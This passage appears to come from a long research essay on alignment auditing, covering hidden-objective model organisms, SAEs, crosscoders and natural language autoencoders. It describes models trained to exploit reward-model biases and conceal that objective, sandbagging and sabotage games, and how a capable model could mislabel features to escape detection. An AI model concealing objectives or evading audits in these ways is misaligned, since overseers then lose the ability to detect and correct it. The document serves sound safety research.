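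## What happens to an audit when the dictionary lacks the concept that matters?

An auditor who suspects a hidden objective can work with a less complete list of features than enumerative safety requires. One revealing entry may be enough, even if the list has many gaps. But a gap is a problem when the missing entry is the concept behind the objective. Researchers at Anthropic have come close to testing that case. They planted an objective in a model and showed that human auditors could uncover it, in two cases with the help of an SAE. AI agents later repeated the audit with an SAE whose training text never mentioned that concept.

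### A model with a planted objective

Developers often train a chat model on scores from a reward model, a second model trained to imitate human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model may learn to exploit them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) turned this problem into a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 mistakes, or biases, that reward models might have. According to their list, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, and to code that ignores Python's usual style for naming variables. They give lower scores to answers that advise people to see a doctor.

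The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these invented biases were real. They had a language model write paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents about the biases and a fictional Oxford study that discovered them, then trained Haiku further on these documents. Next, they trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the 52 biases in ordinary conversations, first on example answers and then by trial and error, using scores that actually favoured those 47.

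The other five biases tested whether the model had learned an objective or only a set of habits. The later training never rewarded them, so a model with only 47 separate habits should have ignored them, but this model exploited them much more often after the training than before. In another test, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a liking for unnecessary blocks of code. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model sometimes put a code block in its answer. Articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect. When the researchers left out the invented documents and did only the later training, the model showed much less of this behaviour.

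Marks and colleagues concluded that the model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. At first it sometimes admitted this when asked. To make it conceal the objective, they made one of the 47 biases a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, and they added hostile questioning to the training.

The researchers count a model as having an objective if it behaves as though it were pursuing that objective in many settings, including new ones. Like Smith's tacit goals, an objective in this sense doesn't have to appear in the activations, but they did find features connected with the objective in this model.

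### Four blind teams

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. They had about a day to look for anything worrying, and up to two more days to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To win, a team had to trace this habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and list more than 90 percent of the biases. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million pieces of general text, about 450 of which were the invented documents.

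| Team | Access | Route to the invented documents | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE entry active on a sentence about worrying behaviour | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | A catalogue of odd behaviours, then a series of SAE entries | 31 hours |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Clues from answers the team had started for the model, then a keyword search | 10 hours |
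| 4 | Conversation only | None | More than 70 hours |

Anthropic had planned for only one team to have SAEs. It split that team in two because one member in New York found the documents within 90 minutes, before most of the others in California were awake. This researcher had run the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE entries active on the full stop. After checking almost 200 entries, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward-model biases.

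Team 2 noticed that the model often changed the subject abruptly, for instance to recommend a film, and found an entry that was active at those moments. The team found more clues in entries with similar directions. It then wrote a prompt listing the odd behaviours it had collected, and the eighth most active entry on that prompt was one for reward-model biases. Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's answers itself, as a private plan about what not to mention. Some of the completions mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team useful search terms.

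Team 4, from outside Anthropic, could only talk to the model and identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviours. The team came close when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10.

Finding the documents determined the outcome each time, because a team that knew about the biases could read the full list in them or ask the model to describe the Oxford study. A real audit may have no such documents. The times in the table are also weak evidence of each method's value, because the teams differed in size and background.

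### What did the SAEs contribute?

The 90-minute win doesn't prove that an SAE can reveal what a model conceals, because Marks and colleagues later got the same result more simply. They ran a semantic search, using a small, separate model to find training documents close in meaning to the New York researcher's sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search didn't use the audited model, so it couldn't have revealed anything the model was hiding. The SAE entry, too, may have been responding only to a general resemblance between texts about AI misbehaviour.

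Other results don't fit that explanation so well. If an auditor searches with a recipe to which the model has added chocolate, semantic search returns more recipes. But the SAE has entries for reward-model biases, and these entries are active on answers like this. Raising or lowering such entries changed how likely the model was to produce the odd behaviour, although for some biases the change was the opposite of what the researchers expected, and they didn't know why.

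The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across 100 ordinary queries. Of the million entries in the dictionary, 83 were active on more than 90 percent of these markers, and two of those represented reward-model biases. The researchers thought of this test only after noticing such an entry active on the marker. Still, the test narrowed the search from a million entries to 83, using queries unrelated to reward models.

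All these SAEs were trained on text that included the invented documents. For the SAEs used in the game, 3.4 percent of the training data was conversations from the later stages of the model's training. An SAE trained afterwards on the general text alone had better entries for the biases. The researchers found this surprising, and guessed that even a few conversations might merge several entries about the assistant into one.

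### The same audit without the documents

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic's researchers introduced AI agents that could play it repeatedly. An agent that could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools won 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the win rate rose to 42 percent.

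Boyer (2025) mentions in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reading-group notes on this work, that the combining agent started from ten reports. If each of ten independent runs had a 13 percent chance of winning, at least one would win about 75 percent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). So the combining agent may often have received a correct report and failed to identify it.

The same project compared two kinds of dictionary. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. The audited model and its concepts were the same in both cases.

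The win rates of 13 and 42 percent measure the agent's general performance, not the gap between the two dictionaries, but they do show how many runs a comparison of the dictionaries needs. An agent that wins 13 percent of the time has about a 25 percent chance of losing ten runs in a row. The chance of an unbroken losing streak falls below 5 percent only at 22 runs.

One worry Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take from the comparison is that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating data. The texts that activate an entry for AI misbehaviour can lead auditors to a document that explains everything, but the entry doesn't help if that document is missing from the collection.

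The other worry is that an SAE learns only concepts that appear often and directly in its training text. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose documents are 1,000 tokens long, and one in every 10,000 is an invented document with 50 tokens about reward-model biases. The concept then occurs about once in 200,000 tokens. By the relation Templeton and colleagues found between concept frequency and dictionary size for Claude 3 Sonnet, that is often enough for a dictionary with a million working entries to include it. If the concept were 1,000 times rarer in ordinary text, the same dictionary would probably have no entry for it.

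These explanations lead to different remedies. If the SAE is mainly a search engine, auditors should focus on getting the training data and searching it well, and a new dictionary won't expose an objective that no document describes. If the dictionary merely lacks an entry, training it on better-chosen text might be enough. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because leaving out the documents removed both the examples the SAE could have learned the concept from and the texts that would have explained the entry to an auditor.

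A 2026 rerun gives some support to the worry about missing entries. Using an SAE trained only on generic text, agents found entries for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. Agents could find that idea with a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, so it was present in the activations. The autoencoder's training text also lacked the documents.

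### An entry that looked like chemistry

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training an SAE without the documents and then using the documents to interpret its entries. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, did something close to this. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents, taught it to exploit most of the biases, and then taught it to conceal that it was doing so. They examined it with an existing SAE, trained on ordinary conversations with the original Llama.

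They looked at the 20 entries most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One of these was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it quoted a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. So an SAE trained without those documents still had an entry connected with the objective.

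In the original Llama, however, this entry responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemical terms, and only sometimes to text about AI. An auditor who trusted a label based on ordinary text would probably have overlooked the entry. The documents made its connection with the objective clear, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game with this model, and they don't know whether the entry would have helped a team that didn't know the answer.

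The SAE result is more interesting because methods that use only the model's output had failed. In the original experiment, asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation revealed the biases in 1.2 percent of transcripts, and having it continue a passage about a misbehaving assistant revealed them in 11.4 percent. In the replication, both rates fell to almost zero after the model was trained to conceal the biases.

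A later analysis of the replicated model, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, found dictionary entries whose activity consistently differed between answers that concealed the objective and answers that confessed it. The difference came partly from patterns of language that the original Llama already had. These entries might therefore track the wording of an evasive answer and fail on a model that conceals in a different style.

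### Results by tool

A single model organism can't show how well auditing tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. There are four models for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests, scepticism about AI regulation and cheating on programming problems. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents that described it. Within each pair, one model had weaker training against confession and the other had stronger training.

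An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
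| Completing an answer already begun, with openings from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs helped little with any of the four types of model. Shifting activations towards honesty made matters worse, because the altered models often produced false reports of their own faults, which wasted the agent's time.

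The SAE did help in one case. Among models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent identified scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The active entries were about AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, so the agent asked about those subjects. AI regulation is a common topic, so it isn't surprising that a general dictionary covers it. Even here, several other tools did better, succeeding in 14 or 15 of the 16 audits.

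In another case a larger dictionary would not have helped, because the dictionary already had a relevant entry that the agent failed to use. The behaviour was writing code that gives the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. The SAE output included an entry for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

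The way the researchers prepared the SAE's output could also have hidden an unfamiliar concept. The raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so a language model first discarded every position in the text where the active entries didn't seem to share a theme. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but if a model connected things that people see as unrelated, the filter would probably discard the evidence of that connection.

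The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2 percent for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and there no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The reward-model organism also got its central concept from documents, so the success of three out of four human teams may make auditing look easier than it is. Training on a narrow set of examples also tends to leave unusually readable traces in a model's activations, and an objective that developed gradually might not leave such traces. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models.

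Other auditing games had mixed results. In *Auditing games for sandbagging*, researchers tried to identify models that deliberately do badly on tests. A brief analysis with SAEs found entries for errors, hedging and refusal that were more active in those models, but the researchers felt this evidence was perhaps too open to personal interpretation. Anthropic had more success in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A person working with an auditing agent caught all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did.

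### Somebody has to know the answer

The designers of all these tests chose the flaw and described it in words before any audit began. AI researchers already had the idea of reward-model bias, and a grader could recognise it in a report. The comparison of dictionaries is therefore good evidence about what happens when a dictionary lacks a concept that people can name. An audit can fail even though the model has the concept, and adding the right text to the SAE's training data can make it succeed. But somebody has to know which text to add, and here the auditors' colleagues had written it.

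The comparison provides no evidence about concepts that people have no word for. Auditors might see an entry for such a concept but be unable to write a correct report, and a grader might not recognise a correct report from an AI agent. The models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, were also weak by current standards, since both date from 2024. Marks and colleagues were unsure whether some of their methods would still work if models got better at keeping secrets.

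A larger benchmark of the same kind would not remove this limit. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) argued that the field should measure its progress with benchmarks. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that great science comes from new ontologies, which "can't be quantitatively compared to previous ontologies". Benchmarks can still show which tool is better at finding flaws that the benchmark designers understand. But the designers can't write a test case for an objective outside their own ontology, so a high score wouldn't show that auditors could find one.

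Researchers might get closer to answering this question by training an auditing agent on text from which they had removed everything about reward models, then asking it to audit the model that exploits reward-model biases. The agent would lack the concept it needed, but the researchers would know the correct answer.

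## Can the dictionary be learned again for each new model?

In the auditing game, AI agents examining the same model failed with one dictionary and won with another. This suggests that a simple way to handle new concepts is to make a new dictionary.

Learning the dictionary again is a strong answer because nobody has to give an SAE a list of concepts. If a stronger model represents something that earlier models didn't, a new SAE can learn an entry for it. On this view, new concepts defeat only plans that keep their old list. Other plans need extra work, but it is the kind of work researchers already do for most new models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, make a similar case for tools that compare two models without labelled examples, which might find "unknown unknowns", meaning new tendencies that no existing test covers.

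### What researchers would have to redo

Training the SAE is one of six steps, and a new concept makes most of the others harder.

1. Collect activations. The concept has to be active somewhere in the text that researchers run through the model. If the model uses it only in difficult scientific work, a sample of web pages may not contain it.
2. Train the SAE. A new concept is no harder to learn here than an old one that is equally common and equally strong.
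3. Label the entries. This is much harder if people have no word for the concept.
4. Find what is new. The entries of two dictionaries have no common numbering, so researchers have to match them. Two SAEs trained on the same model can share fewer than half of their entries, so an unmatched entry is weak evidence of a new concept.
5. Decide what is dangerous. Somebody has to work out what the model could do with the concept.
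6. Validate. Researchers change an entry's strength and check whether the model behaves as the label predicts. A vague label predicts little, so this test can hardly refute it.

The reply to the gap argument is most convincing about the second step. Most of the published evidence also concerns that step, since it shows that researchers can adapt an existing dictionary with few resources.

### How far an old dictionary carries over

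Developers usually make a chat model by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training it on conversations. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues put an SAE from the base version of Mistral-7B into the chat version. The chat model then predicted text almost as well as it did with an SAE trained on its own activations. The base SAE failed on fewer than 1 percent of activations, which had unusually large values. The researchers fixed this by training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens, compared with the 800 million used to train a new SAE.

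The same approach failed on an early Gemma model whose base and chat versions had unusually different weights. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that dictionaries carried over at all but the deepest layer of a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Google reused dictionaries in this way for Gemma Scope 2, its collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. It started each chat model's SAEs from those of the base model and trained them further on the chat model's own answers (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025).

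If we reuse a base model's SAE on a chat model because it works well on average, we may lose accuracy on a concept that matters for safety. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base and chat SAEs on a Gemma chat model and found that the model predicted text about equally well with either. But the chat SAE rebuilt the direction for refusing a request more accurately. Its version had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, where 1 means the same direction, while the base SAE's version had 0.86. Squaring these numbers shows that the base SAE missed about 26 percent of the refusal direction and the chat SAE only 4 percent.

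A base model and its chat version also share most of what they have learned, so they are an easy case for reusing a dictionary. A successor trained from scratch has unrelated directions, so researchers have to convert its activations before they can reuse the old dictionary. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* describes a simple conversion between small and large models. Starting the larger model's SAE from the smaller model's could cut the compute needed to train it by 50 percent.

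Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, tried to avoid retraining the dictionary. They learned a shared space for the activations of four small models and trained one SAE on it. They then froze everything and added a fifth model, OLMo, by fitting only the conversion into and out of the shared space. On the same text, OLMo shared about 24 of its 32 active entries with each of the original four models, as many as those models shared with one another.

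This reuse is impressive, but it could easily lose a new concept. The conversion learns partly by matching the new model to the average of the old ones, and that average can't contain a concept that none of them has. The frozen SAE also has no entry for it. Converting OLMo's activations into the shared space and back lost about 27 percent of their variation, probably because OLMo uses 4,096 numbers and the shared space only 3,072. Stronger models are often larger too, so they may have the same problem. A matching test might not reveal what the conversion dropped, since matching by OLMo's activations still found the right text among 3,600 more than 99 percent of the time. The method also works only for compatible models. In a preliminary test, each candidate model matched a reference model's texts either at least 90 percent of the time or at most 5 percent.

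### Following a dictionary through training

A company can start on the dictionary before the model is finished. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained an SAE on an early snapshot of a model, used it as the starting point for the next snapshot's SAE, and so on to the end of training. Each later SAE needed less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. A company could do this while its model trains and have a nearly complete dictionary on the day training ends. The largest model they tried had 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

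The labels need more care than the entries. Xu and colleagues found that some entries changed meaning during training, such as from one word to another or from a word to a broader concept. A label that was right for entry 5,000 in one snapshot may therefore be wrong in a later one. The entries' directions also kept turning after their meanings had settled, and stabilised only late in training.

Retraining the SAE can move dictionary entries even if the model hasn't changed. An anonymous data release, *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, proposes measuring this movement as a control by retraining the SAE in the same way on a frozen model. Only movement beyond this baseline would be evidence of a change in the model.

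### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for two or more models at once. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2024. They run each model on the same text, and the crosscoder combines the activations into a single list of strengths f, its shared code. It then rebuilds each model's activation from that code with a separate decoder:

a^m ≈ Σ f_i W_i^m + b^m

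Here m stands for one of the models, a^m is its activation, W_i^m is the direction of entry i in that model, and b^m is an offset. The directions needn't have length 1, and their lengths show where an entry belongs. For an old and a new model, researchers can calculate

r_i = ‖W_i^new‖ / (‖W_i^old‖ + ‖W_i^new‖)

An entry for low light that has length 1 in both models gets r = 0.5. An entry for camera tampering with length 0 in the old model and 1 in the new one gets r = 1, which marks it as new before anyone labels it.

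Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of small Pythia models. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of those persisted through more than 60 percent of the snapshots. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, found that some concepts appear only beyond a certain amount of training or a certain model size. Both studies could recognise new concepts only if people or language models had words for them.

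Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders on pairs of models with different designs. Training favours shared entries, because one shared entry can reduce the error for both models. They therefore reserved some entries for each model by fixing their length in the other model at zero. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this method found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but usually gave more false alarms. They considered the extra false alarms acceptable for safety work, where missing a concept is worse than checking one unnecessarily.

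They also compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model. The reserved entries included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Raising or lowering the Qwen entry changed how much Qwen censored its answers on sensitive topics. Nobody had set up the crosscoder to find political concepts, which supports the claim that a new dictionary can reveal what people didn't think to test. However, both concepts were easy to recognise once found.

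A crosscoder is less convenient for monitoring a model in use. Its code adds up contributions from all the models, and Dhimoila and colleagues found that one model's contribution is generally not enough on its own. A company would have to run the old model alongside the new one on every text, or use the crosscoder to find new entries and then build a separate monitor for them.

### New features that were not new

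The original crosscoder also labeled as new many features that were already in the old model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 entries that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most failed a closer check. The cause was the sparsity penalty. It adds up each entry's strength multiplied by its length in both models, and it can mislead in two ways.

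The penalty can make the dictionary miss a weak concept in the base model. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the penalty has a weight of 0.4. When the entry is active at strength 1, giving it length w in the base model adds (w − 0.15)² + 0.4w to the loss. The correct length, 0.15, adds 0.06, while a length of zero adds only 0.0225. Training therefore sets the length to zero, and the concept wrongly appears to be new in the chat model.

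The penalty can also split one concept in two. If a concept has size 1 in both models, the penalty for a single shared entry is 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty for two separate entries, one for each model, is also 2, so it doesn't favor the shared entry. The crosscoder may then list the same concept once as something the chat model gained and once as something it lost.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each apparently new entry they could find in each model's activations. A base-to-chat ratio near zero means the entry is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near one means both models have it. They also prevented most of the errors by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest entries across a batch of texts. Without the penalty, nothing pushes small lengths to zero, and splitting a concept wastes one of the limited places.

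The corrected crosscoder found entries for users stating false information, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons to refuse a request. To test whether these entries affected the model's predictions, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. The half of the entries that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions at the start of an answer, while the other half closed 6 percent.

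Over complete answers, though, all the crosscoder's entries closed just 59 percent of the gap. Swapping in only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of it. The dictionary was therefore missing much of the difference between the two models, which it was built to find. Minder and colleagues also couldn't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses on different texts, because the two models share a single list of strengths. An old concept in a new role may matter just as much for safety, but people would have to investigate it differently.

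### Who writes the labels?

If a person needs five minutes to label an entry, a dictionary with a million entries would take more than 40 working years, so language models have to write most of the labels. McDougall and colleagues had a model explain each entry using texts that did and didn't activate it, then tested the explanation by asking the model to pick out the activating texts from a shuffled set.

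If the labelling model is weaker than the model under study, it may lack the concept. In the case of the attack through an unknown effect in transistors, a weak labeller might see that the texts that activate the entry all mention voltages, and label it "electrical readings". If the test is to tell 50 of these texts from 50 random ones, the label could be enough to sort all 100 correctly, because few random texts mention voltages. But if the other 50 also mention voltages and don't activate the entry, using the label is no more accurate than guessing.

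A computer can find such near misses without knowing the concept, by searching for texts that fit the label but don't activate the entry. People would then examine the entries that no label can predict. There might be many of them, because many ordinary entries are also hard to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes another test that scores a label on how well it describes what happens when researchers change the entry's strength. With this test, researchers could explain some entries that other tests missed.

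A stronger labeller would have a better chance of understanding a new concept. When Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, they could use the more capable Claude 3 Opus to rate their labels. For the most capable existing model, the only equally capable labeller is the model itself or a copy. If that model has a hidden objective, it might mislabel the entries that would reveal the objective. Spot checks by people would probably miss this. If a model mislabelled 10 entries out of a million and people rechecked 1,000 at random, they would have about a 1 percent chance of checking at least one of the 10.

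Researchers could ask the strong model for labels and have an older, trusted model test them. This works if the strong model can explain the new concept in terms the older model understands. Testing would also limit the strong model's ability to mislead, because a false label should make poor predictions on near misses. But a label can correctly predict where an entry is active and still leave out why that entry is dangerous.

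### Noticing a gap without naming it

Researchers might also try to detect that a dictionary is out of date before they know which concepts it lacks. The simplest sign is a larger error when the dictionary is used to reconstruct the new model's activations, but a new concept may not increase that error if a combination of old entries approximates it.

Error can also rise without any new concept, and its starting level varies greatly between dictionaries. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* tested Google's dictionaries on models before and after pruning. The dictionary for Gemma 3 1B left only 1.1 percent of the variation unexplained before pruning, while the one for a Gemma 2 model left 26.7 percent. Removing 30 percent of the Gemma 2 model's weights raised that figure to 28.3 or 36.9 percent, depending on the method. Because an error of 28 percent is nearly normal for the Gemma 2 dictionary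 but would be far above normal for the Gemma 3 one, researchers have to compare each dictionary's error with its own earlier error. Another sign to check is the number of active entries, which fell from 11.4 to 4.5 per token for Gemma 3 when the researchers removed half the weights by the harsher method.

ARC has proposed a more ambitious approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers first collect cases in which they trust the model's behaviour and explain how its internal activity produces that behaviour. In a new case, they check whether the same explanation still holds. In the vault example, the predictor outputs the same video for a thief's fake picture as for the real diamond, but for a different reason. A detector could flag this difference without any concept of a fake picture.

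ARC has worked mainly on the theory of such explanations. Experiments have used simpler substitutes, such as measuring how far an activation lies from those in trusted cases. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested many such detectors on models trained to make systematic mistakes when a particular name appeared in the prompt. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers thought the methods might suit low-stakes uses but would need to improve for high-stakes ones.

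Even a perfect detector would treat an unfamiliar concept as normal if the new model already used it in the trusted cases. A more capable model also does many new things for harmless reasons, so people would still have to investigate the alarms, and would again face the problem of understanding the concept.

### The cost and the delay

The two Gemma Scope releases show how much storage and compute a large set of dictionaries can take. Gemma Scope 2 includes twelve SAEs for every layer of ten models, as well as other tools. Its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The first Gemma Scope stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly a fifth as much, and used about 15 percent as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024).

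The second collection came out in December 2025, about nine months after Gemma 3, but the delay can be shorter. The first collection came out only about a month after the first Gemma 2 models, and a company that wanted to check one model could study a few layers and start before the model was finished.

Suppose relearning and checking a dictionary takes T = 8 weeks: two to collect activations and train the dictionary, one to label the entries and find the new ones, three to decide which are dangerous, and two to validate the results. The company starts using the model internally as soon as the model's training ends and releases it to the public six weeks later. Its staff then use the model for eight weeks before the check is complete, and the public uses it for two. Starting from an old dictionary could save most of the first two weeks, but the other six would remain, and new concepts might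 lengthen them.

If the company also produces a new version every two weeks, the fifth version goes into use on the day the results for the first arrive. One team could check only every fourth version. Four teams working in parallel could check them all, but the results for each version would still arrive eight weeks after it went into use.

Some of these versions may be closely related, so one dictionary might work for several of them after a little more training. The company could also avoid the exposure by holding back each new version until its check was complete. But with T = 8, it would then fall about four versions behind a competitor that put a new one into use every two weeks.

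## Can a model's activations be put into words without a fixed dictionary?

A new dictionary is still a set of numbered directions, and somebody has to work out what each one means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a pair of language models instead of a dictionary. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and the other turns that text back into an activation. People often describe new things by combining old words, so an NLA might work better than a fixed list for new concepts.

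### Passing an activation through text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced NLAs in May 2026. An NLA consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes in an activation where a word would normally enter and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the activation from this description alone. It keeps the original model's layers up to the one the activation came from.

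If h is the activation and z is the description, training makes this loss small on average:

loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from the text. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average loss) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so a reconstructor that always returns the mean scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, if always returning the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's average error is 0.15, the NLA scores 0.7.

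A copy of the model that hasn't been trained to read activations writes nonsense when it receives one in place of a word. The researchers therefore started by cutting off ordinary texts at random points and having Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a model would be "thinking about" at each one. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activations from the summaries. After this initial training, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

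The next stage was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into numbers. Training then makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that led to the smallest reconstruction errors, while the reconstructor learns from the verbaliser's latest output. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

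The loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the variance explained went up. The researchers prevented this with the warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the warm start's style. They then checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

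The warm start might also add words to the explanations that have nothing to do with the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test in which researchers added the same sentence about Carthage to the end of every summary. Reinforcement learning completely removed the sentence from the explanations in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies can't help identify an activation. Subtler features of the summaries can last longer, and the Claude NLAs kept the short paragraphs and bold headings of Opus's summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

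### The hidden objective, without its documents

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the audit of the reward-model organism, they trained both the NLA and a new SAE only on generic text, without the invented documents. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could also talk to the model.

Anthropic's summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the NLA found the root cause in 12 to 15 percent of audits without access to the training data. Agents without the NLA succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then ran the NLA over the answer. Some of the NLA's explanations described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

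This is the best evidence so far that a tool can find a concept missing from the text used to train it, although the agents still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. It mainly helped them trace a behaviour they had already seen to its cause. The researchers had changed the grading rules, which had given too little credit for evidence from inside the model, and checked the new rules against 22 reports they graded by hand.

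The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the audited model. That model had been trained on the invented documents, so the verbaliser's weights already contained some knowledge of them. An SAE starts from random numbers and has to learn each concept from examples. This difference matters for rare concepts. The basic NLA in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), had 500 rounds of reinforcement learning with a batch size of 256, which covered at most 128,000 activations. A concept present in one activation in a million would have had about a 12 percent chance of appearing at all. An NLA can describe such a concept only by using knowledge already in the weights it copied from the model.

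The same inheritance makes the result harder to interpret, because the verbaliser's description might come from information in its own weights instead of from the activation. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that this often happens, and that verbalisation methods can succeed on several earlier benchmarks without access to the target model's activations. In the audit, the verbaliser probably did use the activations to some extent, because the results depended on which layer they came from. The Jacobian lens, which has no verbaliser, also found signs of the objective in the same model.

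The dependence on the layer is a separate problem. The researchers trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth used for the team's general evaluations, often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Auditors who didn't already know the answer might well have chosen the later layer and missed the objective.

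Bazzani and Mossing fed activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B into the verbaliser at once. It became better at naming concepts that they had injected at an early layer, and at finding secret words that some models had learned to conceal. But the reconstructor still had to rebuild activations from only one layer, so training rewarded information from the other layers only if it helped rebuild that one.

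### Does the model know it is being tested?

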